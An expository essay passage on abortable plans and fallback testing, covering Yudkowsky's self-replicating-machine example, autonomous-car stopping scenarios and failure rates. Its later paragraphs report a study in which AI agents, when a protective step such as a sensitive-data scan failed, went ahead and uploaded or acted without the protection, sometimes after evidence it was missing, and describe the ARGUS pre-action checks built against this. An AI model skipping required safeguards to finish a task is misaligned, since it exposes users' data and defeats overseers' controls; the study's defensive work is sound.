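For a task with several steps, designers can choose a plan that is easy to call off. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, calls a plan abortable if it can readily be switched to having very little net impact on the world. In his example, an AI told to paint a car pink begins by building tiny self-replicating machines to do the painting. A shutdown button may stop the AI but leave the machines running. With an abort button, the AI would have built the machines so that one instruction, given at any moment, makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. The AI plans the abort along with the task, so that the combined impact of the unfinished work and the abort is as small as possible.

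This is stricter than being able to undo each step afterwards, as the rollback systems for agents try to do, because it affects which steps the planner chooses. Suppose an agent has to move a traveller to an earlier flight. If it cancels the old ticket first and then halts, the traveller has no flight. It could instead start by booking a refundable seat on the new flight, so that halting leaves the traveller with two tickets, one of which can be returned. Booking first might cost £30 more for the refundable fare, and it ties up the price of two tickets for a few minutes. It also isn't possible if the airline doesn't let anybody hold two bookings. In general, an agent can do the reversible steps first and leave the irreversible ones until everything else is ready.

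Aborting can mean moving to a new safe state rather than returning to the starting one. A surgeon who has to break off an operation still closes the wound, and the workers at Seveso could have made their batch safe by quenching it with water. A planner has to keep a safe state within reach at every step, which may mean keeping a tank of cold water full for years without using it.

Yudkowsky gives a definition and an invented example, but no method for finding such plans. His example also shows that an abort can be hard to carry out. If a million machines each have a one in a million chance of missing the instruction, there is a 63% chance that at least one misses it and goes on making copies. The planner could instead build machines that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, much as Westinghouse's brake applied itself when the air pressure failed. These machines would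 lose working time whenever the signal dropped out, and the planner would have to make sure that a half-painted car and a heap of idle machines are harmless.

### Testing a fallback until people take over

Engineers should test a fallback in every phase of operation, because it may work in most phases and fail in one, as the trip button at Chernobyl did. Testing at random moments isn't enough. If a ten-minute task contains a single dangerous interval of three seconds, 100 random tests have a 61% chance of missing it. Engineers can find such intervals much faster by halting the system before, during and after each step.

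The engineers should also test the stop in simulation with a deliberately wrong model. If the car and the simulated road use the same friction value, the test can't show what the stop does when the car's value is wrong. They can test this by leaving the car's value at 0.7 and setting the road's to 0.2. Once the stop works in simulation, they can repeat the most important cases on a closed track.

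Many tests of a fallback end too early. Kröger and Brettin note that regulations and research often cover events only until the car comes to a standstill, with hardly any details of what happens next. They drew "scenario trees" for five causes of a stop, such as the loss of the car's power supply. Each tree starts with the cause, branches on yes-or-no questions about what still works and who responds, and ends in different final states. In most cases the car could safely reach a minimal risk condition, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design.

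The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so they are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs. They are more useful as a source of test cases. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 combinations of answers, which is too many to try on a road. Engineers can simulate most of them, however, and follow each one until a driver, a repair crew or an operator has taken charge. Reaching that point might take an hour for a robotaxi and can take days for a reactor.

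A test also has to check whether the system kept the required protections, not just whether it finished its task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what AI agents do when a protective step fails. For example, an agent may need to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent can wait, stop, use another scanner or upload the report without a scan. Ma and colleagues ran seven language models on 12 types of task involving files, uploads and databases. When they made the protective step fail, agents went on without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16%. When they placed the fault at random, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs, or 4%. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test of completion alone would have passed those 39.

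In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which an agent kept planning unprotected operations even after receiving genuine evidence that the protection was missing. They therefore built a system, ARGUS, that keeps the safety requirements outside the agent's plan and checks them immediately before each sensitive action. An agent may use a different scanner, for example, but it must scan the current version of the file. In 576 runs with these checks, no agent acted without the required protection, compared with 97 cases in 288 runs without them.

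Blocking unsafe actions leaves some tasks unfinished. When ARGUS also helped the agent find a permitted route, one model's rate of completing tasks with their protections intact was 22 percentage points higher than with blocking alone. If no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues count stopping as the correct result. ARGUS can enforce only written requirements, so designers have to list them before the agent needs another route.

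Developers should report how often a system uses each of its fallbacks, as Zhong and colleagues ask. The rate affects safety as well as usefulness. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2021) judge a stopping condition by how often the car uses it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the stop. At a crash risk of 0.020 per stop, a car that stops in a live lane once every 10,000 hours can expect one resulting crash every 500,000 hours, compared with one every 5,000 hours for a car that stops there every 100 hours.

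A developer could improve the reported rate by making the fallback harder to trigger. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how designers have to find a balance, because a guard that reacts too readily interrupts the system and can make the wider system unsafe, while one that reacts too rarely misses real dangers. A useful report would therefore also count how often the system should have fallen back but didn't, which engineers can estimate by replaying recordings of its normal operation.
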